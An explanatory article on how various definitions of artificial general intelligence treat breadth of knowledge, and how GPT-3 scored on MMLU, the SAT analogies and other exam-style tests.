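# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether GPT-3 has the breadth of knowledge they require

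## What do AGI and GPT-3 refer to?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general rather than narrow ability. People who use the term roughly agree on this but disagree about whether "general" requires knowledge of many subjects, efficient learning, the ability to do human jobs, or performance above the human level. GPT-3, a text-producing program that OpenAI described in May 2020, is useful for comparing these requirements because its abilities were broad but very uneven.

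*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, tested the model on 374 analogy questions of a kind used until 2005 in the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A typical question asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness" (the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy"). GPT-3 got 65% of the questions right, compared with 57% for the average college applicant. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) tested it on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It scored 26% in college chemistry, where random guessing would score 25% on average. Whether these results make GPT-3 "general" depends on the definition of AGI.

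### Where the term came from

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" known to the people who later popularized the term is from 1997. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an unstable arms race. He described AI that would "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and could replace human brains in work ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. It did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. His description combined knowledge, learning and work, which later writers treated separately.

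The researchers who made the term popular had not read Gubrud's paper when they adopted it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial. Narrow AI, he explained in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, "is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much love the phrase but preferred it to the alternatives. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper a few years later.

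The new term was meant to contrast with narrow AI. Goertzel's later paper *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) characterises a narrow system as one that a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure if its context or task changes a little. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, is the standard example. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the appeal of "AGI" to researchers who felt that such projects had drawn the field away from its original goal of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that sorted colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time. She notes that some of the "narrow" work later helped to advance machine intelligence.

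Goertzel rejected the older label "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the builders of systems like Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also had doubts about the word "general". No real system is good at everything, so generality comes in degrees, and he considered a system's degree of generality separate from its degree of intelligence.

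### How GPT-3 works

GPT-3 is a language model, which means it estimates what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, averaging about 0.7 words each. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a good model gives "Paris" one of the highest. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce whole paragraphs.

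The probabilities come from a calculation with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. That was about ten times as many as in any earlier model of the same (non-sparse) type. During training, a computer runs through existing text, compares the model's estimate with the token that really follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. Put formally, training lowers the average of

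−log p(next token | preceding tokens),

which is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1 and grows as that probability shrinks. Every token counts equally in the average, a comma as much as the boiling point of a solvent. OpenAI gave the model no separate lessons in chemistry or French. Whatever its weights hold of either is there because it helped to predict text.

GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Brown and colleagues cut from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled high-quality writing and removing near-duplicates. Another 22% came from WebText2, a set of web pages gathered by following links, 16% from two sets of books and 3% from English-language Wikipedia (the shares are rounded). The team gave extra weight to the sources it thought better,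 so training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. They selected text for quality and variety, not by school subject, so the amount of law or chemistry in the training data depended largely on how much such text happens to contain.

GPT-3's weights do not change after training, so it retains nothing from one use to the next and has only what the weights hold and what the user types. The user's text and the model's answer must together fit in a context window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words. Both are text only. Brown and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 had particular trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They listed the lack of contact with video or the physical world among the limits of their approach.

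Brown and colleagues trained eight models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and used "GPT-3" alone to mean the largest, which has 175 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes, labelled Small, Medium, Large and X-Large, and only X-Large is the 175-billion-parameter model. From 2022 OpenAI released tuned successors known as GPT-3.5, including the first model behind ChatGPT. People often attribute these successors' exam results to GPT-3, which is a different and weaker system.

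### How a user sets it a task

Before GPT-3, the usual way to make a language model do a particular job was fine-tuning: further training on thousands of labelled examples, or hundreds of thousands, which alters the weights. Brown and colleagues left the weights alone and put the task into the text. In one of their experiments the model had to strip out characters that the researchers had inserted between the letters of a word. A prompt for this might run:

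```
Remove the extra characters from each word.
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
g.a!r/d e.n =
```

The most natural continuation is "garden", so a model that predicts this text well also does the task. The prompt is *one-shot* because it contains one solved example. Without the middle line it would be *zero-shot*, with an instruction but no solved examples. A *few-shot* prompt has more examples, typically 10 to 100 because they have to fit in the context window. GPT-3 recovered about 8% of the words zero-shot, 45% one-shot and 67% with a hundred examples, all with the same weights.

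GPT-3 still failed some tasks when given more examples. Its accuracy at reading words spelled backwards ("stcejbo" for "objects") stayed below 1% even with a hundred solved examples. All such puzzles are hard partly because the model receives tokens rather than letters, so it has to work out the spelling inside each token.

Experimenters use the same method for multiple-choice exams. Hendrycks and colleagues showed GPT-3 up to five solved questions from the subject, followed by the new question and the word "Answer:", and took the most probable of A, B, C and D as its answer. This procedure always produces an answer, even if the model has nothing to base it on.

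A score therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. GPT-3 scored 65% on the SAT analogies when the prompt included a few solved examples (the few-shot setting). With an instruction alone it scored 54%, which is below the average applicant's score. GPT-3 is still flexible in a way that matters for the old contrast with narrow AI, because a user can move it from analogies to chemistry by changing the prompt, without reprogramming it.

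It is less clear whether few-shot *learning* is learning, a doubt that Brown and colleagues raised themselves. The model may learn something new from the examples, or it may only use them to identify which of its existing abilities the user wants. They suspected that this varies by task. The model must learn to translate during training, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to learn a language from. Removing symbols inserted into words looks more like learning from the examples, because such words are rare in ordinary text and the model mostly fails without examples.

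Later work has not settled the matter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) leans towards recognition. It says that the examples "activate the right parts of the model", and that this happens only once a model is large enough, originally at around 100 billion parameters. That threshold is probably too neat, since Brown and colleagues found fairly smooth improvement on most tasks across their eight model sizes, with the benefit of examples often growing as models grew. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) analyse the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. They show mathematically that running a transformer block with examples in the prompt gives the same result as running it without them and with slightly different weights in one of its layers. On this account, the examples have the effect of a small amount of training, although the stored weights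 never change and the effect ends with the prompt. Dherin and colleagues still call the mechanisms behind such learning largely unknown.

### Breadth, performance and learning

People debating whether GPT-3 is general often conflate three properties. *Breadth* is how many areas a system covers, *performance* is how well it does in them, and *learning efficiency* is how much new skill it gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience.

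A pocket calculator has enormous performance but almost no breadth. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser contrasts it with the first large language models, which he describes as general though "barely articulate". GPT-3's arithmetic illustrates the contrast. With examples in the prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, but it got only 80% of three-digit sums right, about a quarter of four-digit sums and about a tenth of five-digit sums. It often failed to carry a 1. Any calculator gets all of these right. But with the same weights, GPT-3 could also translate, answer trivia questions, and write short news articles that readers could tell from human ones only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

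Researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, turned this separation into a grid with rows for levels of performance and columns for generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reports that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is near the top of the narrow column. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version of the grid with calculator software in the bottom row, which is for things that are not AI.

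However, breadth partly depends on performance, because someone has to decide how well a system must do in an area before that area counts. GPT-3's 26% in college chemistry, one point above guessing, could mean that it covers the subject very weakly or that it does not cover it. The DeepMind grid does not remove this difficulty. Scientific American notes that its creators did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must perform to count as general rather than narrow.

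Learning efficiency is the property that test scores reveal least. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill is only the output of intelligence, while intelligence itself is how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skill. With unlimited data or built-in knowledge, he reasons, developers can produce a system that does very well at any number of tasks but copes badly with anything else. A calculator is the extreme case, because its makers build in all the arithmetic it will ever have and it learns nothing.

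GPT-3's learning efficiency is harder to judge because it learned on two very different scales. It trained on 300 billion tokens, far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime, which Brown and colleagues called poor sample efficiency. In use, a hundred examples raised its accuracy from 8% to 67% on a puzzle that it had probably never seen. How efficient it seems depends on whether we count the training text, the hundred examples or both.

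## Which definitions of AGI require broad knowledge?

Several definitions of AGI give the most weight to breadth, which was GPT-3's strongest property. Some of them require knowledge of many subjects, while others require the ability to do many kinds of task, so that knowledge matters only where a task calls for it. They also set very different thresholds. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI.

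### General knowledge in the first definition

Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI explicitly mentions knowledge. It requires an AGI to "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", to be able to acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge, and to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the grid of performance and generality, quotes this definition in full when comparing nine definitions of AGI.

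Gubrud did not specify how many subjects general knowledge covers. His third condition gives a rough answer, which is whatever running a factory or an army takes. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, knowledge interested him mainly as something a machine would need in order to replace people. His verbs also matter. An encyclopaedia contains a great deal of general knowledge but cannot acquire more or reason with what it has. (GPT-3, whose weights stay fixed after training, already has trouble with "acquire".)

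Morris and colleagues object to the comparison with the brain in Gubrud's definition because it concerns how a system works rather than what it can do. To them, the success of transformers, which don't learn as people do, suggests that an AGI need not resemble a brain. Without the comparison, the definition still requires both knowledge and the ability to do human work, so a system with only the knowledge would not meet it.

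Most of the other definitions in their comparison do not mention knowledge. They are about passing for human in conversation, having a mind, doing or learning the cognitive tasks that people do, or producing economic value. The exception comes from two authors who believed in 2023 that AGI had already arrived.

### Topics, tasks, modalities and languages

Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google and Peter Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, argue that generality is the key property of AGI and that models such as ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved it in five ways:

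- Topics: their training text covers anything that people have written about online.
- Tasks: they answer questions, summarise, translate, write stories, make decisions and call on other software.
- Modalities: the most popular ones work with images as well as text, and some systems process audio and video or connect to robots.
- Languages: they converse in dozens of languages and translate between them, including pairs for which the training data has no example translations.
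- Instructability: they can take on a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt.

The first item is the closest the essay comes to requiring broad knowledge, but it is a weak requirement because it describes the text developers put into a model and sets no standard for the model's answers. GPT-3's training text would mostly meet it.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attach more importance to instructability. They reason that a model needs it to do anything not demonstrated in its training data, and that an instructable model can attempt any task a user can describe, including tasks its designers never thought of. They also use instructability to distinguish general systems from narrow ones that can do several things, since a model trained on ten tasks still works only within those ten.

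They compare the models of 2023 to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that we now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but it could run programs with loops and conditions, which its predecessors could not. Later computers were better but no more general. In their analogy, invented citations and arithmetic mistakes are defects of a system that is already general, and a system without any such flaws would be a superintelligence.

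The comparison with ENIAC works better for a model's slowness than for its errors. ENIAC's operators could repair it and rerun a calculation until they had the right answer, but rerunning a model that guesses at chemistry only produces more guesses. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig set some standard of performance by describing the models as competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that people can pose it in language and measure the result. But they do not specify what counts as competent. Morris and colleagues argue in their reply that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality is "not yet sufficiently performant".

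### Levels of performance and generality

The DeepMind grid is meant to prevent this kind of dispute. Morris and colleagues measure performance against people, and they count towards generality only the tasks on which a system reaches some chosen level of performance, so a higher level usually means a smaller range. They use six levels:

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
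|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | not applicable | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
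| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

The examples are those in the June 2024 version of the paper, and Morris and colleagues call their placement approximate.

From Competent upwards, the percentiles are harder to reach than they look because the comparison is with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in it. If we extend the rule to school subjects, a Competent score in chemistry would have to match the median person who knows chemistry, rather than the median adult, who has probably forgotten most of it.

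A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging overall. People who disagree about whether a system is an AGI may only have different levels in mind. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard corresponds to Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's, which concerns economically valuable work, corresponds to Virtuoso AGI.

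To be placed in the general column, a system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, "including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills", so broad knowledge is not enough. Morris and colleagues include learning because nobody can prepare a system for everything users will want from it. They would also test whether a system asks for help when it should.

Morris and colleagues suggest a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. The pass mark would be very high but probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at that level. This is hard to reconcile with a pass mark below 100%. Whether a system as uneven as GPT-3 qualifies depends heavily on how many failures the pass mark allows.

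### Scoring a model against a well-educated adult

Dan Hendrycks, who led the team behind the 57-subject test, proposed a more concrete standard in October 2025. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth.

To decide what an adult's abilities are, they turn to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists developed it from more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Most of the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to people individually now follow its scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt it into ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system with all 100 points is an AGI. They scored two later OpenAI models, GPT-4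 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
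| Total | 27 | 57 |

General knowledge has five areas worth 2 points each: commonsense, science, social science, history and culture. To earn the commonsense points, a system must answer more than 85% of questions correctly on PIQA, a test about everyday physical situations, and more than 80% on a test of ordinary moral judgement. It gets no credit for passing only one, and it may not use a search engine.

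For the three academic areas, Hendrycks and colleagues use Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American secondary-school students take in college-level subjects. The top mark is 5, which often puts a student at around the 80th percentile of test-takers or higher. In science, a system earns 1 point for a 5 in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2 points for a 5 in at least two. For physics, it must get a 5 on two separate exams. The same scoring applies to five subjects in social science (psychology, microeconomics, macroeconomics, human geography and comparative government) and to four kinds of history (European, US, world and art). In all three areas, the tester should also check that the system has not just memorised the answers.

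The last 2 points are for culture. One is for current affairs, such as who the US president is, and the system may search the web for this part. The other is for popular culture and involves pictures and sound. A tester might show a photograph of a famous person, or play the start of "White Christmas" and ask for the next word. GPT-4 got no points for culture and full marks in the other four areas.

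These rules are looser than "general knowledge" suggests. A system can earn all 6 academic points with six of the twelve subjects and know nothing about the other six. Law, medicine and engineering are not among the twelve. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are testing for "appreciable knowledge" of each area, and they acknowledge that their selection does not cover the full range of subjects. The standard for the six subjects is fairly high, though, since most educated adults could not get a 5 on an AP exam years after leaving school.

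"A Definition of AGI" gives general knowledge 10 of its 100 points. Even if reading, writing and mathematics also count as acquired knowledge, a system could get at most 30 points from knowledge. GPT-5 scored 29 of those 30 and was still 43 points short of AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 points in total, of which 18 came from general knowledge, literacy and mathematics, and none from reasoning about new problems.

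Hendrycks and colleagues also separate having knowledge from recalling it accurately. Four of the points for memory retrieval are for not making things up. A sample question is which strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought one. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 earned any of these points, although both had nearly full marks for general knowledge.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten scores equally "to prioritize breadth", by which they mean breadth across abilities, not subjects, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90 points with no long-term memory and so have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. The scores also involve judgement, because people grade many of the tasks by hand and may come to different totals.

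Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the points at all. Addition lets a strength such as knowledge make up for a complete lack of something else, while in people, he argues, a severe weakness in one ability holds back the others. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten abilities scored from 0 to 100, he replaces their ordinary average with

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p).

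When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more. At zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 the harmonic mean, both of which fall to almost nothing if a single ability is missing. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7% on this measure and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (His starting figure for GPT-5 is one point above the current one.)

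The effect is even larger for a system that scores 100 for general knowledge and 0 for everything else. Its ordinary average is 10. With p at one half, the formula gives (√100 / 10)², which is 1, and the average over the whole range of p is also about 1. Hendrycks and colleagues treat such a system as 10% of the way to AGI, while Fourati would put it at about 1%.

### What a forecasting website asked for

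On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone who writes a question about AGI must specify in advance what will count as AGI, so that someone can later rule on the answer. Two of these questions have become common reference points. Neither has the status of a scholarly definition, but one contains the most exact requirement of broad knowledge in this literature.

Anthony (2020), a user of the site, asked in January 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI would appear. Philosophy Bear, in *Language models are nearly AGIs but we don’t notice it*, a blog essay from late 2022, reproduces the criteria as they then stood. The system had to:

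- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation;
- score at least 90% on sentences whose pronouns can be understood only with commonsense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages;
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A judge in the Turing test could ask about any subject, but none of the four criteria directly tests knowledge across subjects. The question was still open in October 2025.

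The more demanding question does include such a test. Barnett (2020) opened it in August 2020 under the title *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In the version that Philosophy Bear copied, the system had to pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, assemble a complicated model car, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It also had to show competence in diverse fields by reaching "at least 75% accuracy in every task and 90% mean accuracy" on MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the 57-subject test from Hendrycks's team. The MMLU requirement must have been added later, because Hendrycks's team published the test only in September 2020.

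The wording has since changed again. Longterm Wiki's *When Will the First General AI System Be Devised*, a copy of the page from February 2026, keeps the 90% average but not the 75% minimum in every subject. A copy from March, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, has the same wording. The question was still open then, and forecasters estimated that the first general AI would arrive in September 2032.

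Without the minimum score, the new rule no longer requires knowledge of every subject. A single score of 74% was enough to fail under the old rule. Now a system could do no better than guessing in seven of the 57 subjects and still average just over 90%, if it were perfect in the other fifty. Real models are unlikely to have such uneven scores.

Metaculus also had a question about the knowledge requirement alone. In *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields*, isinlor (2020) asked about MMLU, and the site resolved the question with the date 20 June 2025. The general-AI question was still open the following spring. By the site's rulings, AI became competent at answering questions across many fields before it met all the criteria for general AI.

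Philosophy Bear objects that these criteria require sight, hearing or the use of hands. Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American author, would have failed them, though she was plainly a general intelligence. The same objection applies to the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, where someone who can neither see nor hear loses at least 20 points. It applies more strongly to Fourati's measure, because two scores of zero bring most of his averages close to zero. Philosophy Bear also objects that the more demanding set of criteria is too hard, since almost no human could meet all of it, and would settle for a "reasonable go" at almost everything a person could do by reading and typing text.

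### Knowing about subjects and doing tasks

That last proposal is about tasks, while the MMLU clause is about subjects. MMLU's 57 tasks all consist of multiple-choice questions and differ only in subject, so a system that could only answer such questions could still get full marks. Tasks and subjects are easy to confuse here, partly because MMLU has "multitask" in its name and the old Metaculus clause asked for 75% "in every task".

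A single subject can also involve many tasks. A person might summarise a rental contract, translate it, find two clauses that contradict each other, and write to the landlord about them. These tasks all fall within one small area of law, but a system could be good at some and very bad at the rest.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig list topics and tasks separately, while Morris and colleagues define generality by tasks alone. The abilities that Morris and colleagues would test include language, mathematical and spatial reasoning, social skills, learning and creativity. Their list, which they do not present as complete, omits factual knowledge. They also review a definition by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who proposed tasks such as understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. A model could answer every exam question about programming and still be unable to write such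 a program.

GPT-4 scored 8 points out of 10 for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning, which shows how much the two can differ in one model. But knowledge can't be completely separated from other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues note that recognising an image, or working out what another person believes, takes general knowledge as well as other abilities. A tester can measure knowledge only by setting a task, so a low score may reflect trouble with the task rather than ignorance of the subject.

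### Four readings of the criterion

The requirement that an AGI know about many subjects, or the *breadth-of-knowledge criterion*, therefore has no single source and no agreed pass mark. It can mean at least four things, from the most lenient to the strictest:

- (a) The system can attempt questions in any subject.
- (b) Averaged over many subjects, it does better than guessing and better than a person with no special training in them.
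- (c) It knows what an educated adult knows in every major field.
- (d) It reaches expert level in every subject.

Reading (a) is close to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's "topics" item. Taken literally, it requires almost nothing, because a program that answers "C" to everything also attempts every question. It is more meaningful if the answers must be relevant and in the system's own words, which earlier narrow systems could not manage outside their own field.

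Reading (b) resembles the Emerging level of Morris and colleagues, where a system equals or slightly outperforms an unskilled person. It needs both comparisons because an untrained person may do only a little better than chance on a hard multiple-choice exam. Reading (b) also uses an average, so good results in some subjects can hide complete failure in others.

Reading (c) applies the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues to knowledge but, unlike their scoring, requires knowledge of every major field. A system that knew no chemistry would fail (c), but it could still get 10 out of 10 for general knowledge under their rules, as long as it did well in physics and biology.

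The old Metaculus clause is closest to reading (d) because it sets a minimum score of 75% in each of 57 subjects, although a specialist might score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this reading because they want to measure what one well-educated person can do, not the "superhuman aggregate" of what all such people know. No human is an expert in every subject, so anyone who makes (d) a condition of general intelligence has to explain why people count as generally intelligent.

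## How did GPT-3 score on exam-style tests?

To judge whether GPT-3 meets the stricter readings of the breadth-of-knowledge criterion, we need its scores in many subjects and people's scores on the same questions. MMLU, the 57-subject test, is the main source for both. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper also reports results on trivia, school science and reading. The best-known results, on bar and medical licensing exams, are mostly for GPT-3.5.

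### How MMLU works

University students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free sources online. Many are practice questions for exams, including the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions, and the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Others come from undergraduate courses and from material for readers of Oxford University Press books.

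The subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social sciences, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "other", which includes medicine and business. Some fields appear at more than one level, so the 57 subjects cover fewer than 57 fields. For example, high school psychology has questions like those in AP exams, while professional psychology uses practice questions for a psychologists' licensing exam. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside five questions per subject as solved examples and another 1,540 for adjusting the test settings. The test itself has 14,079 questions, with at least 100 in each subject.

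One college biology question is about a cancer that affects 1 in 400 people in a population and is caused by a completely recessive allele, b. (An allele is a variant of a gene, and a recessive one has an effect only in people who inherit it from both parents.) The question asks what proportion of people carry b but are not expected to develop the cancer, assuming the population is in Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium. The options are (A) 1/400, (B) 19/400, (C) 20/400 and (D) 38/400.

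In Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium, a person's two copies of a gene are like two independent draws from the population's pool of alleles. If b makes up a share q of the pool, then a proportion q² of people have two copies of it. So q² = 1/400, q = 1/20, and the normal allele makes up the other 19/20. A carrier has one copy of each. Since b can come from either parent, the proportion of carriers is

2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400,

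which is option D. The wrong options are numbers that a student could easily reach by mistake: 1/400 is the proportion with two copies, 20/400 is q, and 19/400 is what you get if you forget to multiply by two. The question therefore tests calculation as well as knowledge of genetics.

Each prompt named the subject and gave the five solved questions before the new one. The letter GPT-3 rated most probable counted as its answer. If A, B, C and D had probabilities of 20%, 31%, 22% and 27%, its answer was B, and it got no credit if the correct answer was D. GPT-3 also had to choose the letter in a single prediction, without writing out any working first.

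### GPT-3's scores on MMLU

GPT-3 answered 43.9% of the questions correctly. The three smaller versions did about as well as guessing. All scores in this table are percentages:

| Model | Parameters | Humanities | Social sciences | STEM | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-3 Small | 2.7 billion | 24.4 | 30.9 | 26.0 | 24.1 | 25.9 |
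| GPT-3 Medium | 6.7 billion | 26.1 | 21.6 | 25.6 | 25.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-3 Large | 13 billion | 27.1 | 25.6 | 24.3 | 26.5 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 (X-Large) | 175 billion | 40.8 | 50.4 | 36.7 | 48.8 | 43.9 |
| UnifiedQA | 11 billion | 45.6 | 56.6 | 40.2 | 54.6 | 48.9 |

Without the solved examples, GPT-3 scored about 37.7%, so it kept roughly two-thirds of its lead over guessing.

GPT-3's best subject was US foreign policy, at 69%, and its worst was college chemistry, at 26%. On 100 questions, a guesser's score typically varies by about four points, so 26% is no evidence that GPT-3 knew any college chemistry. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects that depend on mathematics or calculation. It scored 29.9% in elementary mathematics and 35.0% in college mathematics, compared with 47.4% in college medicine. It also scored especially low in professional law and on questions about whether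 someone's behaviour is morally wrong.

Hendrycks and colleagues give two human scores for comparison. Untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scored 34.5%. The expert score of 89.8% is an estimate, and no group of experts took the whole test. For questions taken from real exams, the researchers used the 95th-percentile test-taker's score, which is around 87% for the USMLE. Where they had no such score, they made an educated guess. The estimate therefore describes something like a panel of top candidates who each answer only the questions in their own field. GPT-3 scored about nine points above the crowdworkers and 46 below the expert estimate, and it did not reach expert level in any subject.

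Raw scores make weak test-takers look more knowledgeable than they are, because guessing alone earns 25%. Suppose that someone knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. Their expected score is

k + (1 − k)/4.

GPT-3's 43.9% then corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers, the crowdworkers' score to 13% and the expert estimate to 86%. This calculation is too simple, because test-takers can often rule out one or two options without knowing the answer, but it gives a better idea of the gaps between the scores than the raw percentages do.

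UnifiedQA scored five points higher than GPT-3 with about a sixteenth of the parameters. Its developers made it by fine-tuning T5, a Google language model, on existing collections of questions and answers. Hendrycks and colleagues did not train it further for MMLU. Its best subject was marketing, where it scored 82.5%. Even a smaller version with 3 billion parameters averaged 43.7%, almost the same as GPT-3.

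GPT-3 had no such training in answering questions, which probably lowered its score. But fine-tuning does not explain the whole difference, because GPT-3's predecessor, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, reached only 32.4% after fine-tuning on similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that T5 benefited from a larger set of training text.

### The tests in OpenAI's own paper

MMLU did not yet exist when OpenAI described GPT-3, so Brown and colleagues used older tests. The results closest to an exam are these, again in percentages:

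| Test | Guessing | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | 20 | 53.7 | 65.2 | 57 (college applicants) |
| TriviaQA | near 0 | 64.3 | 71.2 | 68.0 (system with document search) |
| AI2 science questions, easy | about 25 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 92.0 (UnifiedQA) |
| AI2 science questions, challenge | about 25 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 78.5 (UnifiedQA) |
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 87.2 (UnifiedQA) |
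| RACE, middle school | 25 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 93.1 (best fine-tuned model) |
| RACE, high school | 25 | 45.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 (best fine-tuned model) |
| Winograd schemas | 50 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 90.1 (best fine-tuned model) |

The SAT analogies are the only test in the table with a score for ordinary human candidates. Given one solved example, GPT-3 scored 59.1%, higher than the average applicant.

TriviaQA has no answer options, so GPT-3 had to produce each answer itself, without looking anything up. It still outscored a fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents. It did much worse on two other tests of factual knowledge. It scored 41.5% on WebQuestions and 29.9% on Natural Questions when given solved examples, and under 15% on both without them. Brown and colleagues note that Natural Questions tends to ask for very detailed knowledge from Wikipedia, which may have been more than GPT-3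 could store.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge consists of science questions from American exams for grades 3 to 9, or roughly ages 8 to 15. (People often call it ARC, but it is unrelated to Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles.) Its "challenge" set contains only questions that simple search and word-statistics programs got wrong. GPT-3 answered about half of them correctly, 27 percentage points below UnifiedQA. Solved examples helped GPT-3 much on only one of the school science tests, OpenBookQA, which combines elementary science with everyday knowledge.

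RACE's questions come from English exams for middle and high school students. Each question is about a passage in the prompt, so a low score suggests poor reading comprehension more than missing knowledge. On the high school questions, GPT-3 scored 43 points below the best model.

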